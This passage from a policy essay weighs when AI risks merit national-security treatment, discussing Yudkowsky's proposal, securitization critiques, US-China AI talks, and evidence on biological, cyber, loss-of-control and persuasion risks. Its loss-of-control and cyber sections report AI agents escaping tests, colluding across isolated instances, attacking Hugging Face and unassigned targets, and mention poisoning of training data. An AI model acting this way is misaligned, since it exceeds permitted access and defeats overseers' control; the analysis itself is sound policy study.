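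Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents. The comparison is only partly fair, because nuclear engineers can base their estimates on records of how often pumps and valves fail, while estimates of extinction from AI are informed guesses. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 make loss of control more credible, but they don't show how often it would end in extinction.

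Yudkowsky replies that the builder should have to prove safety, as an engineer does before opening a bridge. This is a good argument for making companies test their models or stop training them. It is a weaker argument for bombing another country, because people who want to start a military conflict also have to show that it is necessary.

### Extinction against war

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky asks readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own policy might cause. The disagreement depends partly on how likely an air strike on a data centre is to start such a war, and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and a 2022 study estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion, mostly through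 famine. As a rough calculation, suppose a strike carried a 10 percent risk of such a war. The expected loss would be 500 million lives, so the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than six percentage points to prevent more expected deaths than it caused.

If extinction is almost certain without the strike, as Yudkowsky believes, the strike could easily meet that condition. If the total risk is 10 percent and comes from several developers, destroying one data centre would probably not reduce it by six points. A strike with only a 1 percent risk of nuclear war would need to reduce the danger by much less. The case for a particular strike therefore depends on how much it would reduce the danger, not on the overall chance of extinction. There is a separate dispute about whether strikes would reduce the danger at all.

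Some supporters would also count future generations. Five billion deaths would leave survivors who could rebuild, while extinction would prevent every later life. On this view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is extremely valuable. But if the number of possible future people is large enough, a one-in-a-million reduction could seem to justify an action that is certain to cause a war, and few people would trust a government that reasoned this way. A nuclear war could also destroy the cooperation that a ban depends on.

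Yudkowsky's better reply is that a clear threat may make the strike unnecessary. Russia might never build a cluster if it knew the allies would destroy it. He adds that the allies should announce such a threat even if they were wrong about the danger, because Russia needs to know what they will do. He is right that surprises are dangerous, but the threat affects Russia the same way whether or not the allies' belief is true, so a sincere mistake could start a war.

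### Acting in humanity's name

MIRI's draft would let members use force against countries that never signed it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, ask whether such a policy safeguards humanity or globalizes power. A Brazilian could reasonably ask the same of the draft's Executive Council. The United States and China host the companies creating the danger, yet their governments would decide what Brazil may build, and Brazilians could not vote for either. Sears also counted Russia as a third state able to endanger humanity, but the council would not initially include it.

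Yudkowsky concedes that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that striking a non-member would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. But Israel claimed to be protecting Israelis, so the case is weak support for the view that a state may act for humanity.

The strongest reply is that whoever builds a superintelligence doesn't ask for consent either. If Brazil trained one that might kill everyone, it would impose that risk on eight billion people, including those in countries that had chosen to stop. A state that tried to prevent Brazil from doing so could say it was defending its own population, and would not need to speak for anyone else. MIRI's draft makes this argument when it cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though it is a legal question whether that right extends so far. The reply also depends on the danger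 being real, and Brazil might disagree in good faith that it is.

Consent is easier to establish among members, because a country that signs Article XII accepts in advance that others may attack its hardware if it breaks the rules. The coalition could reserve force for members and rely on export controls against everyone else, but this would leave the gap that worries Yudkowsky. It could also require approval from a larger council before any strike, though this would cause delay.

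A government that appeals to humanity's survival should at least accept the limits it imposes on others. Yudkowsky insists that China must see that the United States is not seeking an advantage, and under MIRI's draft the United States would lose its technological lead. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre while American companies trained larger models at home, other governments would have good reason to think it was protecting that lead.

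## The view that most AI harms belong to ordinary law

Most AI harms are familiar. A fraudster clones a voice, a chatbot libels a teacher, or a hospital's software miscalculates a dose. Courts and regulators already deal with fraud, libel and faulty medical devices, so some critics want governments to handle AI under ordinary law by default. They accept that AI can do great damage, but they think anyone who asks for secret orders or emergency powers should first show that criminal law, liability, licensing and inspection would fail.

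These critics go further than supporters of the narrow view such as Deudney, who wanted to reserve the security label for violent threats. They worry about the label's effects even when the threat is real.

### The language of threat and the language of risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American texts on AI use two kinds of security language, that of threat and that of risk, and they prefer the second, which is milder. In the power-grid case, an official who speaks of threat might warn that China is preparing to black out American cities, while one who speaks of risk might point to software flaws that AI makes easier to find. In ordinary politics, officials would ask whether repairing the flaws is worth higher electricity bills.

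Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages in their twenty-five texts with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. The code "security" occurred 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Security" appeared together with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times.

The texts differed most by institution. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, about 20 percent of the codings were "regulation" and less than 2 percent were "militarization." In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3 percent were "regulation" and about 11 percent were "militarization." The report also mentioned China 696 times.

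They conclude that governments should bring AI risks into ordinary policy where they can, because managing risks allows more lasting cooperation than naming enemies does. However, the language of risk can also make insecurity seem permanent. Some rules, such as the reporting duty in Biden's order, need no security label, since drug makers and aircraft builders face similar duties. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government probably could not register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability without securitizing AI first.

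The counts are good evidence that American institutions talk about AI differently, but they can't show that the wording caused any policy or that milder wording leads to better cooperation. A security commission probably wrote about China because that was its job. Long reports also produce more coded passages than short statements, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't report checking whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. Their recommendation may still be right, but testing it would require comparing how policies or negotiations turned out.

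### Safety standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race is making the United States less secure. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start with the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb, developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the everyday risks people already accept. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and let society decide how much to tolerate.

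Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and some AI safety organizations now make that decision themselves, and that they justify this by citing a race with China and speculative dangers to humanity's existence. They also accuse these groups of loosely using established terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

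Suppose an army wants software that classifies vehicles in drone images as military or civilian. A safety engineer would identify a hazard, such as mistaking an ambulance for an armoured car, get a decision on how often that error is tolerable, and test whether the software stays below that rate. An official worried about China might accept the software as soon as it makes no more mistakes than an average analyst. Khlaaf and West reject that standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A tired analyst may misjudge one ambulance, but a software fault could cause the same error for every ambulance with the same markings. An enemy that discovered the fault could exploit it.

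American engineers developed strict standards during a nuclear arms race, which counts against the claim that a race leaves no time for them. But this history doesn't prove that talk of a race with China has weakened such standards, because commercial pressure and the novelty of the technology could have the same effect. Khlaaf and West also group people who want armies to adopt AI faster with people who warn of extinction, some of whom, including MIRI, want frontier development to stop. Their argument is itself an appeal to national security. It supports stricter testing of military AI, which a defence ministry could adopt while still treating AI as a security issue.

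### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays will give institutions time to adapt.

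They therefore prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions on who may build or obtain powerful models. They expect restrictions to become harder to enforce as models become cheaper to build. Restrictions also concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that a single failure does more damage, and they may deprive defenders of useful tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most protections against misuse to be outside the model. A model asked to write a polite email inviting someone to open a link usually lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, whereas an email provider can check the sender, the link and how many identical messages went out. Making the power grid more resilient would mean repairing software, training engineers and keeping spare transformers, which would also help after a storm.

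This approach works well when harm depends on wide adoption, but attackers can use AI before institutions such as hospitals adopt it. In July 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Slow adoption offers no protection against a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay doesn't address how a state should respond to a rival's weapons.

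### Secrecy, weak courts and self-fulfilling rivalry

Civil-liberties critics fear that security powers will hide mistakes and abuses from courts. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government was monitoring them. The government kept secret whom it was monitoring. Four months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that intelligence agencies were collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under another law. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized that collection.

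AI could create the same problem. If a secret order required a company to cut off users who asked suspicious questions about viruses, a vaccine researcher might lose access without learning why. She could not easily challenge an order she had never seen. Judges who saw the order might still defer to the officials' predictions because they have few ways to check those predictions.

Other critics worry about the effect on rival states. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. For example, an American official who wants more money for AI may say that China is about to overtake the United States. If Chinese officials respond by increasing their own spending, Americans may then cite the increase as proof that the warning was right. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of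 a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, but it still built hundreds of missiles in the following years.

Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The commentators have an interest in saying so, but China's small orders for the H200 also support the claim. However, China set ambitious targets for its own chip industry in 2015, seven years before the first American controls on AI chips, so the controls may have sped up the effort but did not start it. The arms-race objection is a good reason to check claims about a rival carefully, but it doesn't show that the rivalry would disappear if Americans stopped talking about it.

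### Floyd's conditions for exceptional measures

Not every critic wants to rule out security powers. The political scientist Rita Floyd asks when a state may use them in *The Morality of Security* (2019), which adapts the centuries-old theory of just war. She gives five conditions for starting a just securitization:

1. There is a real existential threat, one likely enough to be taken seriously.
2. The referent object is morally valuable because it meets basic human needs.
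3. The actor sincerely intends to protect that object.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
5. Exceptional measures have a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than the alternatives.

Suppose a company has built but not yet released a model that can design a virus more contagious than any natural strain. Officials want to seize the model by secret order, without a hearing.

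Such a virus could kill millions, so the threat is grave enough. Whether it is real depends on what an attacker could do with the design. A trained virologist may gain a great deal from it, but someone who can't grow the virus in a laboratory gains little. Under Floyd's theory, officials need evidence about the steps that now stop people from making such weapons, even if they are frightened and the public believes them.

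The people who might die are clearly morally worth protecting. "AI dominance" would do badly on this condition, because people can meet their basic needs in a country that ranks second in AI.

The officials' other decisions are clues to their intention. If they seize this company's model but let a politically favoured competitor release an equally dangerous one, protecting the public is probably not their real aim. Handing the model to their own weapons laboratory would raise the same suspicion.

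Whether the seizure is proportionate depends partly on the harm it would do. The same model might help researchers design vaccines, and a company that fears losing its work may hide dangerous test results from the government. These harms are small compared with a likely pandemic, but not compared with a remote chance of one. Officials could reduce them by letting approved laboratories keep using the model.

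Seizing the model might work before its release, but once it has been published, a law requiring DNA suppliers to check orders and customers would probably do more. These checks would also catch people who used a different model or none at all.

Under Floyd's conditions, an emergency seizure of an unreleased model could be permissible if strong evidence supported it, but a permanent secret regime for all biological software would be much harder to justify. She also sets conditions for how states carry out such measures and when they must end them. If screening became reliable, for example, the emergency measures should lapse. A practical weakness of the theory is that the officials who want the power often hold the evidence. A court or an independent scientific panel could check their claims even if the public could not see the details.

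### Is ordinary law up to the job?

Supporters of the security label answer that ordinary law is too slow, and the American record in 2026 partly supports them. In *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, published in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, 李 and 赫德林 note that no federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September does not require them to notify regulators. According to iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want the independent board that will oversee the checks to meet by the end of January 2027.

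But the security route has not been much faster. As 李 and 赫德林 point out, the Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator, and its recommendations will need enforceable measures to give them effect. Some states have already passed incident-reporting laws. A civilian regulator can also act quickly if it already has the legal powers. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after a crash in Ethiopia. It was the aircraft's second crash in five months, and the two killed 346 people. The FAA had the legal power to respond quickly but had not recognized the danger in time.

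Another reply is that companies cannot defend themselves against states. An AI company can hire guards and security engineers, but it can't run spies in a foreign intelligence service that is trying to steal its models, so it may need classified warnings and government help. The government can provide this help without bypassing the courts. After hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft email servers in 2021, the FBI had to respond urgently, but it still obtained a court warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of private computers in the United States.

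The strongest objection to this view is that some harms cannot be undone. Compensation does little good after a pandemic, and nobody can recall a published model. Resilience also helps less when the harm may be too large to absorb. But ordinary law can also prevent harm. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and nuclear plants need a licence before they operate. Licensing AI models would let a government stop a dangerous one before its release and let the company contest the decision. The risk of irreversible harm therefore supports control in advance more clearly than it supports exceptional powers, except where the danger appears before a legislature has created the necessary regulator.

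### The US–China talks of 2026

Critics often say that security language prevents rivals from cooperating, and the AI talks between the United States and China partly test that claim. Fudan University traces the talks to a November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The article suggests that Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship.

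The United States and China held the first session of a new AI dialogue in September 2026, during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the session. Trump and Xi met in Washington soon afterwards and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

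The United States and China did not publicly settle what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the two countries to agree on what a major risk is, what they must report and how quickly. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The channel between the two governments therefore depends partly on ordinary legislation that has stalled in Congress.

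The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to AI chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but at the meeting Xi still called for joint work against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

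In an interview after the talks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

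The effect of calling an AI risk a security problem seems to depend on what people want to secure. Both governments could lose hospitals or power stations to a runaway AI agent, so treating that risk as a security problem gives them a reason to talk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a similar point about biological weapons: a state that requires safeguards on AI models to protect its own people may make other countries safer too. But when the aim is to stay ahead, one side's gain is the other's loss. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

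Other explanations are possible. Trump and Xi were on good terms, and the recent escapes of AI agents had made the danger easier to see. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times, Chan suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. If so, the pursuit of leadership may have helped cooperation in this case, although a president who thought he was losing might reject such talks.

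Moving the AI talks out of the security agencies may have made them easier to hold, but cooperation didn't depend entirely on that move. In November 2024, after talks led by security officials, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces can also cooperate while regarding each other as dangerous. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3, and naval safety in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Using the trade channel also carries a risk, because the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

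The incident channel will matter most if an AI agent from one country breaks into a sensitive system in the other. Officials who are told that the break-in was an accident will have to decide whether to believe it, and that will be harder if they have spent years describing the other government as the main threat. They could check the claim against records that a company had to file under an ordinary reporting law.

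## Which AI harms meet the tests, on the evidence of 2025 and 2026

A government that wants to treat an AI risk as a security threat has to decide how severe and likely the harm must be, and how strong the evidence must be. Supporters of the four views disagree about which values count, but they all need to answer these questions. There are no past cases of the worst AI harms, so officials have to rely on laboratory trials, model tests, a few real incidents and expert judgement.

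### A formula and a list

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out a formula that American security agencies commonly use:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the damage that follows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone attacks a power grid, half of all attacks succeed, and a successful one kills 200 people. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200, or 10 deaths a year. If engineers repair the software so that only one attack in ten succeeds, the expected loss falls to 2, although the attackers are as capable as before. The federation gives the real example of polio, where vaccination greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus.

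The federation treats the formula as a rough guide because the three terms affect each other. For instance, attackers look for weak targets. If 90 percent of attacks on one power company succeed and 10 percent of attacks on another do, an attacker who picks between them at random has a 50 percent chance of success, but one who checks first will choose the weaker company and have a 90 percent chance. AI makes checking easier, so a calculation that treats the terms as independent may understate the danger. The federation adds that threat and vulnerability can be hard to separate. A company's poor oversight of its own AI system is a vulnerability, but if the system escapes, it becomes the threat.

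Researchers at RAND sort the dangers by type instead. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee about the problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would create, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. He defined AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

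- **Wonder weapons.** A state might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AI might change what makes armed forces strong, for example by giving an advantage to those that search over those that hide.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** A model might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to an amateur how to develop a dangerous weapon.
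- **Artificial entities.** An AI system might act independently, cause harm its designers never intended, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** The race to build AGI might lead to war, even if governments are wrong about what the technology can do.

RAND's list helps a defence ministry check its plans for gaps, but it contains no probabilities. Mitre called the arrival of AGI plausible and its timing uncertain. The list omits unemployment and unfair treatment, so it reflects a choice about which values count. The formula doesn't make that choice, because "consequence" can include lost jobs as well as lost lives.

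Addressing one of the five problems can also make another worse. In an interview with RAND, Mitre said that a crash programme to build AGI first might secure an American lead but push China to race, which would make the world less stable. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI, but a country that ignored it could get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. A government that assessed each harm separately would miss these conflicts.

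### How much evidence is enough

The federation borrows the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI abilities change quickly, while researchers need time to study their effects. A government may adopt the wrong rules if it acts too early, or face harm it cannot undo if it waits too long. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges security leaders to be ready to change their plans whether or not they expect rapid progress, because some measures that now look unnecessary will later seem urgent.

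This argument strongly supports planning, which does little harm if the danger never arrives, but only weakly supports seizing a company's model or bombing a data centre. The more harm a measure does, the better the evidence for it should be. The EU court applied a similar principle when it required solid grounds in the telecommunications data case.

The federation also wants policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive early enough for them to change course. Governments publish employment figures every month or quarter, so they can see job losses growing and respond. But doctors might discover an engineered virus only after it had infected thousands of people. It therefore makes sense to act on weaker evidence about engineered viruses, at least with measures that do little harm, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

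### Why expected deaths do not settle the matter

Ranking harms by expected loss can put a catastrophic AI attack below road crashes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to make a virus that kills a million Americans. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, according to the federal road safety agency. The yearly chance of an attack would have to reach about 4 percent for the expected deaths to match.

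Expected loss is a reasonable guide to spending, and the comparison may mean that road safety deserves more money. But a government can't determine from expected loss which institution should act or what powers it needs. Few people would want an intelligence agency to run road safety, even though crashes kill far more people than the attack would on average.

One difference between an attack and a road accident is that an attacker intends harm and may adapt to defenses. A crash barrier keeps working because no one is trying to defeat it, but people planning an attack may switch to another virus once suppliers start checking orders for the first. To stop them, a government may need informants and some secrecy, which would not improve road safety.

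Irreversibility matters as well. A road death is permanent for the victim, but the country can learn from one year's crashes and build safer roads the next. A million deaths in a few months could overwhelm hospitals, and the virus might circulate for decades. The average also doesn't show how uneven the risk is. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the attack has about a 5 percent chance of happening at least once in fifty years, so most likely nobody dies from it, but if it happens, the deaths come within months.

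Preventing some harms also requires powers that only states have, such as the ability to spy on a foreign weapons laboratory or deter the government that runs it. Cities, car makers and the police can prevent many crashes without such powers, with safer junctions, better brakes and speed limits.

None of these features alone makes a harm a national security threat. Burglary is intentional, for example, and the extinction of a rare beetle is irreversible. The case for treating a harm as a national security threat is strongest when it has all three features and could kill many people. Probability also matters, because officials can imagine many disasters that are very unlikely.

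### What security practitioners believe

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87 percent were working or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included diplomats, intelligence officials and retired generals. Everyone answered general questions about threats, timelines, warfare and policy, and specialists could also answer questions about cyber, nuclear, or chemical and biological risks.

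| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| What are the top three AI threats to US national security? | Adversarial misuse 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| When will AGI-like systems arrive? | Median best guess 2032 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
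| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher; most put it lower |
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | 54% expected an increase; 7% expected a reduction |

Many respondents seem to think AI could operate outside human control without causing mass death. The median estimate for loss of control within ten years was 33 percent, yet most respondents put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 10 percent, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1 percent. The top threat, "adversarial misuse", is hard to interpret because it combined biological and cyber weapons in one answer.

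The institute says that 61 percent judged the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they would accept. That is about 34 people, because only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. About nine of those 34 chose the same range for both, so they may not have thought the risk was too high.

The institute invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, so people already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. All respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey and funded the Federation of American Scientists' report. Everyone saw the possible answers in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, before the public learned of that summer's most serious AI incidents, so those incidents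 cannot explain the high estimates for loss of control. The results are good evidence of what American officials fear, but weaker evidence of how likely the harms are.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

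Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have given no benefit.

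The models seemed to help modestly. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

A real attacker might have better models, more time and a team, but would first have to find or build a working laboratory, which the researchers provided to participants.

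AI seems to help much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In another test, the best model answered 43.8 percent of specialized virology questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise. According to an analysis the paper also cites, people overstate how hard the hands-on work is. No published study has yet shown that a new human pathogen designed by AI works in the laboratory, although researchers have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

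The danger therefore depends on who uses the model. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain information but still struggle in the laboratory, while organized groups can combine that information with their members' skills. An insider at a research institute may already have the materials and permission to use them. A state programme gains less relative to its existing abilities, but a small improvement could matter more because the state has the staff and equipment to exploit it.

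Developers' findings in 2026 fit this pattern. In June, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to recreate a known dangerous virus. The trial compared an early version of the Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The comparison was sensible because withholding Beam achieves little if a published model helps just as much. But the result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one virus.

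Developers and governments may also need different thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) counts an AI system's help as material only in scenarios with at least 100 casualties. That is a sensible threshold for a company to add safeguards, but it is far below the number of deaths that could threaten a state's survival.

Chemical weapons raise a smaller version of the problem. Chan and colleagues recall that researchers used a model designed to find medicines to generate tens of thousands of possible toxic molecules within hours. Someone would still have to make and spread the chemical, which, unlike a virus, does not copy itself. Among the roughly 25 weapons specialists in the practitioner survey, 64 percent were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on biological research with both peaceful and military uses, compared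 with 41 percent for chemistry.

Biological weapons have the strongest claim to count as a national security threat based on severity, intent and irreversibility, though their likelihood is much less certain. The evidence supports testing models and screening DNA orders, but it does not show that a current model would enable a typical novice to cause a pandemic.

### Cyberattack

Evidence of AI's ability is stronger for cyberattacks, because researchers can let models attack realistic networks without endangering anyone. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model was the first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could break into many well-defended critical systems without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given a general instruction.

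The designation is OpenAI's own judgement. Developers have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their models can do, so outside tests are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, by tampering with software that others would install, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for those attacks, so the result is evidence about how well the model can be controlled as well as about its hacking ability. OpenAI says the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

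A successful break-in doesn't necessarily endanger lives. In December 2015 hackers working without modern AI cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours. An attack that damaged equipment across a large region in winter could be far worse, but no known AI-enabled attack has had such effects.

Defenders can use the same models. Of the 42 people who answered the practitioner survey's cyber section, 81 percent thought AI was very likely to improve every type of cyber defence listed, yet 57 percent expected it to favour attackers. These answers are compatible if attackers can exploit a new flaw immediately while companies need weeks to fix it. Several respondents worried most about rural power companies and water utilities, which often can't afford good security. For these targets, the vulnerability term in the federation's formula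 may matter more than the newest model.

Large attacks on essential services meet the severity and intent tests, and the evidence of AI's ability is strong. The case for irreversibility is weaker because engineers can usually restore a network, although patients can die while it is down.

### Loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own. Between July 11 and 13, some of them broke out of the test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

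METR concluded that the agents' behavior seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test would score them. The incident shows that a system can do real damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, which is also how Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to become dangerous. It does not show that AI systems in general try to escape human control, because there was no sign of a plan to take power or hurt anyone.

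The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but it is less clear whether anybody could readily have stopped them. Operators can't stop a system if they don't know that it has escaped, and OpenAI discovered that the agents were probably responsible only on July 20, a week after the attack. It then moved to contain them.

Other incidents that summer suggest the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite a *WIRED* report that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment. Congressional Democrats and Republicans asked OpenAI for information, and state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask whether the incidents happened close together because the models had crossed a common threshold of ability or by coincidence.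 They also ask what instructions the agents had received, since a badly worded test can make an obedient agent appear to rebel.

Researchers had told many of these agents to hack, and the victims were websites and computer networks, not hospitals or power stations. These escapes fall far short of a system that could survive every attempt to shut it down. The evidence supports better isolation, constant monitoring and prompt reporting of incidents. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If so, governments will soon have better evidence of how serious they tend to be.

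### Persuasion and fabricated evidence

AI systems can now change what people do as well as what they say they believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These experiments still differ from a real election, where most voters never have a long conversation with a political chatbot and rival campaigns could use the same systems.

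Propaganda can also reach people through the data used to train AI models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a Digital Forensic Research Lab study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the number of English-language items in the archive from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 to about 40,000. The lab also got a large American model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. But 40,000 pages are a tiny part of the archive, and a model that can repeat an article on request does not necessarily spread its claims.

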